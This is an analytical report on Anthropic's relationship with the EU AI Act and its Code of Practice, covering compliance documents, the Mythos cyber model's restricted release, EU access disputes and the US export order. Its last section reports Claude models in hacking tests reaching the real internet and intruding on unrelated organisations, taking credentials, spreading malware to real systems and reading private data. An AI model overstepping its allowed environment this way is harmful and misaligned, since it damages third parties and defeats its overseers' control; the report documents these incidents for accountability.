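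*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal is good evidence that the Commission didn't force them, although it had made refusing unattractive.

### Meta's objections

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, objected that the Code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also predicted that the Code would hold back frontier AI in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on it. He did not name the measures in the remarks Kroet quotes, so readers have to look through the Code for ones that fit.

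The Code does leave some legal uncertainty. Following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and it relies on phrases such as "similarly safe or safer" that a company and an official could easily interpret differently. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published that October, more than a year after companies began signing the Code, gives Kaplan some support. It examines the commitment that requires a company to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. The report applies several methods of legal interpretation to this commitment and finds that the measure on dividing up these responsibilities most needs clarification.

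However, a company that refuses to sign faces more uncertainty. The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells non-signatories to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, so Meta may still have to work through the same ambiguous text. The FAQ adds that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing.

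Kaplan's second objection, that the Code goes further than the Act, is stronger. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable models to test them, but doesn't require outsiders to take part. The Code normally requires outside evaluation, as well as free access for some independent evaluators after release. It also calls for companies to promote a "healthy risk culture", which Article 55 does not mention. Google's complaint about copyright suggests that Meta was not the only company to think the drafters had gone beyond the law.

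But the Act deliberately left these details to the Code, and a code that only repeated Article 55 would have been useless. A developer that thinks a measure exceeds the law can decline to sign and argue that something less is enough, as Meta did, or sign only the chapters it accepts, as xAI did. Kaplan was right that the Code goes beyond the Act's wording. His claim is less convincing if he meant that the Code enlarged Meta's legal duties, because a voluntary document can't do that. The risk for Meta is that officials will treat the Code as the standard for everyone, and the advice to compare other measures with it suggests that they might.

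Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the Code in remarks quoted by Andrews, describing it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and suited to their needs. This would not have reassured the campaigners, because the companies had had much better access to the drafters than everyone else.

### Anthropic's reasons and conditions

In its July statement, Anthropic wrote that the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and that the company had long supported all three. It gave nearly as much space to economics. It said AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s, and pointed to drug discovery at Novo Nordisk, legal work at the start-up Legora and the European Parliament's digital archives. The only catastrophic risks it named were from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It did not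 mention hacking, manipulation or the copyright chapter.

Anthropic set mild conditions in its statement. It said that Europe would benefit from the Act and the Code "if thoughtfully implemented", and that the rules had to stay flexible. It noted that the industry was still working out how to assess the risks the Code covers, and said that bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group it had helped to found, had a "critical role" in this. Unlike OpenAI, which had set conditions for signing, Anthropic described what should happen afterwards. Its conditions look like an opening position for later arguments over how to interpret the Code.

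Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had published its own proposal for AI transparency rules. The rules would cover only the largest developers, for example those with annual revenue above $100 million, and would require each to publish a framework explaining how it assessed major risks. The company wrote that "rigid government-imposed standards would be especially counterproductive" because testing methods go out of date within months (quoted in Axios, 2025). The Code is considerably more prescriptive than this proposal, since it includes testing times and reporting deadlines. It still leaves companies a good deal of choice over methods, so Anthropic could sign it without contradicting itself, but the signature is poor evidence that Anthropic wanted rules this detailed.

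### Why Anthropic probably signed

The signature is weak evidence about Anthropic in particular. OpenAI had committed ten days earlier and has since described itself as the first US company to sign. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft also signed. Google criticised the Code in the same announcement that it was signing, so a developer did not need to believe in the Code to sign it. Anthropic's belief in outside scrutiny may well be sincere, as it had argued for compulsory third-party testing in 2024.

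Lighter supervision is a better explanation because it applies to all of them. The Commission promised signatories narrower enforcement and "increased trust", and Bertuzzi reported that they could also expect smaller fines.

Signing also carried little risk at first. The AI Office said it would assume good faith and would not necessarily treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they needed time to carry them all out. The Commission could not enforce the duties on new models for another year, or on models already on the market for another two years. Signatories could also withdraw.

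Anthropic may have had less work to do than other companies to meet the Code. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic came first, but with only 34%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, not from the Code, and they thought low scores might be natural in such a young field. Cohere also signed the Code, so companies didn't need a strong existing framework to sign.

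Reputation probably mattered more to Anthropic than to most signatories, because it presents itself as the careful AI company. Refusing a safety code that OpenAI had just accepted would have embarrassed it. Meta had less of a reputation for caution to lose, and had already criticised the Commission's work on general-purpose models as bad for innovation.

Anthropic could also gain from rules that bound its rivals. The exception in its own policy for less careful competitors shows that it had thought about being undercut. The Code does not bind companies that stay out, but it gives officials a standard for judging compliance with legal duties that also apply to Meta and DeepSeek. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, a Californian law that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. It praised the law for sparing smaller companies unnecessary burdens, which suggests that it was thinking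 of its large rivals. No document shows that this was the deciding factor when Anthropic chose to sign the Code in July 2025.

Signing offered the prospect of lighter supervision and required little at first, which would have been enough to persuade any of the large signatories. Anthropic's principles are a better explanation for the warmth of its statement than for its decision to sign.

### The framework and the model documents

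For the first four months after Anthropic signed, its closest published document to the safety framework required by the Code was version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was two months older than the Code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a table from that November, sets companies' frameworks beside the Code's measures and lists this version for Anthropic. OpenAI's framework was older, from April. Google DeepMind and xAI had both issued frameworks since signing.

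Anthropic released several models in those months, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It may have given the AI Office a separate, unpublished framework, which the Code allows. It may also have relied on the Office's promise to be patient.

In December 2025 Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53. In a Transparency Hub summary last updated on 23 July, Anthropic (2026) says the framework also serves "other regulatory requirements", presumably including the AI Act. One document can reasonably meet the requirements of both laws. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from the nonprofit evaluator METR, for example, draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53.

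By July 2026 the framework covered the four risks that the Code requires it to cover: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy still had thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

Anthropic's own policy had left out persuasion and had no threshold for hacking, but both risks now appear in the document it wrote for regulators. This is the best public evidence that regulation changed what Anthropic does, at least on paper. California's SB 53 may have had as much influence as the EU Code. The Code probably had more influence on the inclusion of manipulation, because it requires companies to assess that risk by name, whereas SB 53 is about catastrophic risks.

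Anthropic also publishes a system card with each new family of models, covering the models' abilities, limits, safety tests and some training details. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it explains why it thinks continuing is justified despite the remaining dangers. The report goes to the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, and outsiders can review it. The schedule fits the Code's six-month limit for updating reports on the most capable models.

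But the Code requires different documents. Anthropic writes system cards for the public and decides what to put in them, while the Code's Model Report goes to the AI Office and has a prescribed list of contents. Comparing the two can show only that Anthropic does similar work, not that it has met the requirement. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI published an outline in July 2026 of how its practices matched the Code. Anthropic's closest equivalent is the compliance framework.

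### The signatories' group

In early 2026 the AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce, where companies that have signed the Code discuss how to apply it. The AI Office chairs the group and must convene it at least once a year. Members can comment on draft guidance and discuss new research. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI Rules* (Werner, 2026) reports that most signatories joined. Anthropic presumably did too, since it had promised to work with the Office on the Code. The Office publishes only high-level summaries of the meetings, subject to commercial confidentiality, so any positions Anthropic has taken there are not public.

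*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that participants at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company may consider releasing a less safe model if its competitors have already done so. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained such a clause. The AI Office said that companies could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with proper evidence and procedures.

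At the same meeting the Office explained that studying how people use a model can form part of the monitoring the Code requires after release. It also went over companies' duty to tell copyright holders which web crawlers they use. These clarifications are useful, but they also lend some weight to Meta's complaint about uncertainty, because the signatories were still learning what parts of the Code meant two weeks before the Commission could start to enforce the Act.

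### Summaries of training data

The Act itself requires companies to publish a summary of each new model's training content, using a template from the AI Office, so the duty applies to Meta as much as to the signatories. This is one duty that outsiders can check fairly directly.

The template requires little detail. The company picks one of three size bands for each type of data, and the top band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words). It ticks boxes to show whether it used public datasets, licensed data, its own web crawler, user data or synthetic data. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that a company that trained mostly on licensed data ticks the same box as one that licensed a single dataset, and that nobody audits the answers.

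When Maynard compiled his list, shortly before enforcement began, he found summaries for 11 models and none from Anthropic. He thought most of the missing companies were relying on a transitional rule, which gives models already on the market in August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. The rule can't explain Anthropic's absence, because he was looking for a summary of Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model. Anthropic's disclosure at that point was a paragraph in its model documentation.

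The picture had improved by late 2026. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a survey by an Irish research group, found 80 summaries from across the industry, including one for Fable 5. Either Anthropic published its summaries around the time that enforcement began, or Maynard missed some of them, which is possible because there is no central register. The survey grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness, from A+ down to F. These are its results for six developers:

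| Developer | Signed the Code? | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 8 | C, with one C+ | D+ | 6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Google | Yes | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Mistral | Yes | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 2 | C and C+ | C | 0 |
| Meta | No | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |

Anthropic's grades are slightly worse than OpenAI's and Google's and almost the same as Meta's. The modest template only partly explains them, since the French developer Pleias got A+ on both measures for one of its summaries. The six Claude models without a summary run from Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic released all of them after the duty took effect. The AI Accountability Lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary and asks readers to send in any summaries it overlooked. Meta and xAI also had fewer models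 on the researchers' lists, so they had fewer chances to omit a summary.

Even so, the table gives no sign that signing the Code made a company more open about its training data. Open Future, a European group that campaigns for open access to knowledge, had criticised three signatories for releasing new models without adequate summaries. Its *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argued that this was worse from companies that had signed, because they had explicitly committed to the duty. That seems fair, and judging by the survey, it applies to Anthropic for the models it released in the first months after signing.

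### What outsiders cannot check

The Code's most important requirements are much harder to check than the training summaries. Because the full Model Reports go only to the AI Office, nobody outside Anthropic and the Commission can tell whether Anthropic sent its reports on time, whether officials found its arguments for release convincing, or whether it has reported a serious incident. Outsiders also can't tell whether external evaluators had the 20 business days the Code suggests, or whether Anthropic's security would stop the attackers the Code describes.

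Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a full report could help someone steal a model or get past its safeguards. But it means the independent assessments of 2025 and 2026 graded only what companies had chosen or been required to publish. Anthropic's first place in the study by Stelling and colleagues is evidence that it had the most complete published framework of the 12, not that it complied best with the Code.

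The AI Office itself may not get all the information it needs. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that safety depends on judgements such as what counts as safe, when a test is conclusive and when to stop testing. She writes that companies don't have to disclose these as decisions, so officials can't hold companies to account for them. She proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make them visible without dictating how companies make them.

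She perhaps understates what the Code already requires, since a Model Report must explain in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable. But a company can do this without mentioning the tests it decided not to run. An official who wanted to know about those tests would have to ask, and until 2 August 2026 the Commission could not penalise a company that declined to answer.

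## April to September 2026: London tests Mythos while Brussels waits

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations, most of them American, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. AISI tested Mythos Preview before deployment. No EU body could use a Mythos model until September.

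Press reports often refer simply to "Mythos", but three related models had different users:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 Glasswing partners, then about 200 from June |
| Mythos 5 | June | A small number of approved organisations |
| Fable 5 | June | The general public; the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with more safeguards |

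### Why governments wanted access

Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. Governments, banks and hospitals everywhere run this software. Someone who learns of a flaw early can repair it or exploit it, so a country without access to the model depended on others to find and report the flaws in its software.

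*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that European banks were among the most alarmed, because they run ageing software and the top American banks already had the model. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, told Schaefer that releasing such models selectively created a bottleneck, with consequences for Europe's control over its own technology.

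Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It considered the skill of finding flaws in software separately from the skill of turning known flaws into working attacks.

On the second skill, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw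 and raised four false alarms.

Mythos was a real advance, mainly in building working attacks, the skill that attackers most often lack. Defenders can already find flaws with older tools, but a model that can do this would let less skilled people do serious damage.

### AISI's tests

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports two kinds of test. One was a set of separate puzzles like those used in 2024, when the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed most apprentice-level tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

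The other test was a simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI calls "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Unlike the puzzles, which test one skill at a time, a real attack requires dozens of steps in the right order across many machines. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole simulation, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

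AISI had made the attack easier than many real ones. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and it lacked security tools that companies often have. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI had told it to attack and had given it access to the network, so it didn't have to break in first.

AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The finding is still worrying because many organisations are weakly defended.

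Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part with ordinary computers, so the failure is poor evidence about its skill with industrial systems. AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving when it reached the limit, so an attacker who paid for more tokens might get further.

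In May AISI published results for a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The earlier Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A company can evidently make a model much better at hacking without renaming it, so a government that tests a model only once may have an outdated result.

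This seems to have happened with AISI's first published test. Epoch AI identifies the weaker version as an early internal one and the stronger version as the one Glasswing partners received on 7 April. AISI got the stronger version only after publishing its April results. If Epoch AI is right, about 50 organisations were already using a more capable model than the one in AISI's report.

The tests were also becoming too easy. AISI measures progress partly by the longest hacking tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend, but AISI couldn't measure precisely by how much. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, even with a small budget. AISI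 is now building simulations with active defences.

### What the published test gave each side

AISI's results gave Anthropic outside confirmation of its warnings about Mythos. A company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, and CMS acknowledged that sceptics would suspect a publicity stunt. CMS then cited AISI's results as a reason to take the warnings seriously. AISI had no product to sell and had tested rival models in the same way.

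AISI's results support Anthropic's claim of a large step up in hacking skill. But AISI tested the model on practice systems, so the results do not confirm Anthropic's claim that it had found thousands of serious flaws in real operating systems and browsers.

Testing by AISI gave Britain an early warning about Mythos. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that AISI had tested the model and had already taken action based on its findings, The Decoder reported. Details of that action are not public. AISI's published advice to organisations was to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep thorough logs. It also referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity authority. This advice is sensible, but it did not require secret access to Mythos. The government probably benefited more from having its own measurement of the model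 while others still had to rely on Anthropic's.

### Brussels asks for access

Authorities elsewhere in Europe knew much less in April. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had talked to Anthropic and learned something about how the model worked, but couldn't test it, according to The Decoder. ENISA wouldn't say whether it was in contact with Anthropic.

Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 17 April that Anthropic and the Commission had discussed the company's models, including hacking models not yet available in the EU. Anthropic also briefed the Commission on the risks of Mythos, according to a Politico story summarised in The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown*. The Commission therefore had Anthropic's account of the model and could read AISI's, but could not run its own tests.

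The European Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined, reportedly because of the short notice. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, told the committee that talks with Anthropic had not produced access to Mythos. She also said that "our analysis of the model" had found significant capabilities. The office had no access, so its analysis must have relied on other people's tests and Anthropic's own documents.

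Hans de Vries of ENISA was calmer, and told the hearing that frontier AI was "not security's doomsday". He said companies were already repairing their software with help from less sophisticated models. Epoch AI later found that earlier models were already very good at spotting flaws, which gives his view some support.

By 11 May OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its own restricted hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who was leading the talks for OpenAI, said that AI labs shouldn't be "the sole arbiters of cyber safety". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the same day that officials had met Anthropic four or five times but that these talks were at a different stage.

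Schaefer reported two possible reasons for Anthropic's reluctance. One was that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds. Harry Law, a University of Cambridge researcher, suggested the other, that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks or bureaucracy. He said AISI had a proven record, while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity".

Both reasons are plausible. LaCasse cites a Politico report that some AI Office officials thought the office was understaffed. But Law's explanation implies a circular problem for the EU, since an authority can't build a record of testing restricted models until a company lets it test one. AISI was at the same stage in 2024, when Anthropic began by letting it test a model that neither side expected to be alarming.

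Anthropic changed its position at the end of May. After meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, it offered to let ENISA join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported the offer on 1 June. The next day, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would get Mythos Preview. The Free Press Journal reported that some were in France and Germany. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government, among others, before the expansion, which suggests that Washington had become less opposed to sharing the model.

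### An offer, with no working access

In early June, ENISA had an offer of access to Mythos but not access itself, though some headlines could have given the impression that it did. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, an ENISA official said the agency did not have active access, and the EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes an ENISA source who said that even future access "has not yet been confirmed". The two sides still had to agree terms.

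*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 19 June that a new American order had cut ENISA off from the model. This is hard to reconcile with what ENISA had said about two weeks earlier. No published account describes ENISA using the model in between, and a meeting planned for 18 June was still about how to arrange secure access. ENISA probably lost the prospect of access, at least for a while, rather than access it already had.

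### The American export order

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

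According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration, which found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company argued that recalling a product over such a narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

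Anthropic also cited AISI in its defence, saying that AISI, the US government and others had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch and that no tester had found a universal method. The order stood anyway. This is Anthropic's own summary of the testing, but it is a second example of AISI's work helping the company in public.

The order also exposed a weakness in Britain's position, since Washington could evidently overrule Anthropic's permission within hours. Anthropic's statement mentions no exception for allied governments, so the order as described there shut AISI's British staff out of the two new models along with everyone else.

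The order, as Anthropic described it, named only the two newer models, not Mythos Preview, and some early partners kept access to the preview. Constantin names Dragos and Cisco, but both are American companies, so their experience doesn't show whether foreign partners kept access too.

Anthropic made the offer to ENISA before it released Mythos 5, so the offer was presumably for Mythos Preview. In that case, the order did not directly forbid it. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* nevertheless treated the offer and the order as directly conflicting. They probably did conflict in practice, because Anthropic would have been reckless to send a hacking model to a foreign agency that week without asking Washington.

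The US government relaxed the order in two stages. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. On 30 June the department withdrew all the remaining controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that exporting the Mythos or Fable models no longer required a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

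Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable 5 would return to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only to selected American organisations that the government had approved. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Anthropic would coordinate with the government before giving the model to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad.

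After 30 June, the export order no longer stopped Anthropic from giving ENISA Mythos 5. The company was still seeking Washington's agreement, which is understandable after it had lost two products for nearly three weeks. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much of the remaining delay was Anthropic's choice.

### July to September: ENISA gets Mythos 5

Anthropic appeared before the internal market committee on 14 July. The committee had asked for Sarah Heck, the head of public policy, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. Greenberg said Anthropic would work with the US government on a lasting framework that customers and other governments could rely on. White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* quotes the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak as concluding that "Anthropic doesn't care about Europe".

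At the same hearing Sioli described a new EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which she said provided "a blueprint to organize access to the models", including the choice of trusted users. The EU evidently had no such plan when it began asking for Mythos in April. This partly supports Anthropic's account, since a company shouldn't hand over a dangerous model before the recipient knows where to keep it and who may use it. But the lack of a plan doesn't explain why organisations in France and Germany could join Glasswing in June while ENISA could not.

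On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Techzine reported that the two sides had argued for months over the nature and scope of access, and that ENISA could use the model only for defensive purposes. ENISA did not get access to the newer Mythos 5.1.

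Reports differ on the length of the delay because they count from different models. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) gives three months, which fits the release of Mythos 5 in June. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* counts five months from the announcement of Mythos Preview, and notes that ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. That comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI had already released its model while Mythos 5 was still restricted. OpenAI's offer of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May is a better comparison, and it also reflects badly on Anthropic.

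ENISA's access was also less useful than AISI's had been. ENISA could look for flaws that European organisations needed to repair, but others had been using the model since June, so its tests came too late to influence the launch.

### Why a signatory could leave the EU out

Anthropic had signed the Code, and CMS saw little doubt that Mythos was a model with systemic risk. But the Code did not oblige the company to give the model to the AI Office or ENISA. It entitles the AI Office only to a report and gives ENISA no right to be among the independent evaluators who can use a model after its release.

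Anthropic could meet the Code's requirement to assess and reduce Mythos's risks without giving European officials access to the model. Limiting the release could also help it comply. Mondaq points out that the EU's guidance suggests staged access and vetted users as ways to reduce systemic risk, which is roughly how Project Glasswing worked.

The report is due when a model goes on the EU market, and a restricted release can count. The European Commission defines placing a model on the market as first making it available in the Union, through a programming interface, a cloud service or other means. The definition sets no minimum number of customers and does not require a public launch. Under the Act, supplying a model free of charge can also count if it happens in the course of a commercial activity.

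In April, Mythos Preview was probably not on the EU market. The known partners were mainly American, and Schaefer reported in May that European banks and software companies couldn't use it. But some partners, such as Amazon and Apple, have staff and customers in Europe. The Commission's definition also covers models used internally for work that is essential to a product for other people, so an official could have asked whether Anthropic was using Mythos Preview to build the Claude products it sells in Europe. Nobody seems to have made this argument in public.

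CMS also noted that the Act can apply when people in the EU use the output of an AI system from elsewhere. The firm thought it unclear whether this would cover a model that was blocked in Europe but that someone used to hack European computers.

Anthropic's position weakened in June, when French and German organisations joined Glasswing. Once they could use Mythos Preview, it was available in the Union in the ordinary sense. Anthropic could have replied that Glasswing was still testing, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. CMS thought in April that this exemption would probably apply. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but CMS believed Glasswing was not such a test.

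That view is hard to accept after the programme's first two months. By June the partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, which looks much more like using a product than testing one. The better reading is that Mythos Preview was on the EU market once the first European partner could use it, and that Anthropic then had to report to the AI Office. But the Commission's definition comes from non-binding guidelines, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

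Mythos 5 is a simpler case because Fable 5 is the same underlying model with more safeguards. Fable 5 was available to users worldwide by 1 July, so the underlying model was on the EU market even though Mythos 5 itself was not on sale there. The AI Office should therefore have received a report on the model's hacking abilities over the summer, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

Before 2 August, the Commission had no enforcement powers and was still assuming good faith, so any breach would have had few consequences. It could have designated Mythos as a model with systemic risk, but by mid-May it had not. Designation would have confirmed Anthropic's duties but would not have given the Commission a copy of the model.

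In May Regnier had said that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed". ENISA received Mythos 5 less than six weeks after those powers took effect, by agreement, as AISI had. The prospect of a legal demand may have encouraged Anthropic to agree, but the company had made its offer in May, and Regnier credited the outcome to "constructive engagement".

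## August to December 2026: the EU questions Anthropic under the AI Act

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Three days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during safety tests. By early December the Commission had sent Anthropic formal questions and a follow-up, had received replies, and was reportedly preparing an investigation.

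### From a question to a fine

Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, including Anthropic.

Officials would normally work up to a fine in steps, though they need not take every one:

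1. They talk to the company and ask for documents, which it can decline to provide.
2. They send a formal request. It must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
3. If the company doesn't answer, they send another request and can fine it for ignoring that one.
4. If the answers are insufficient, they can evaluate the model.
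5. They can order the company to reduce a risk or take the model off the market.
6. They can fine the company for breaking the rules, after sending it their preliminary findings and hearing its reply. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

The third step comes from Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Stan writes that refusing a request is enough for a fine. Euractiv's version fits better with the title of the first requests, "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a simple request, but it can fine a company for not answering only after a binding decision. The AI Office seems to have adopted the same two stages.

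### The incidents in Claude's tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests and found three similar incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

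In each test, Claude had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional organisation's computers. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. This was incorrect because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. Claude reached the real internet and got into systems belonging to unrelated organisations.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began the review. It identified the three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July, although it couldn't immediately reach one of them. The other two had not noticed the intrusions.

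Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the company's first search, which it had left to AI agents, had missed it. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that was going to investigate the first three.

| Model | What it did | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
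| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took login details from a real company and reached several hundred rows of its data, over four runs | 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put malicious software online, which ran on 15 real systems, and got into a security company's infrastructure | 30 July |
| An internal research model | Broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real | 30 July |
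| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained control of a third party's system and read one person's private information | 9 September |

The fourth incident dates from January 2026, although Anthropic had written in July that the earliest incidents were from April. The company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Accounts that count three incidents rely on the July disclosure, and some reporters were still using that number in December. Neither count includes a further case, which would bring the higher count to five. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's own tests. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, and Anthropic treats the case separately in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

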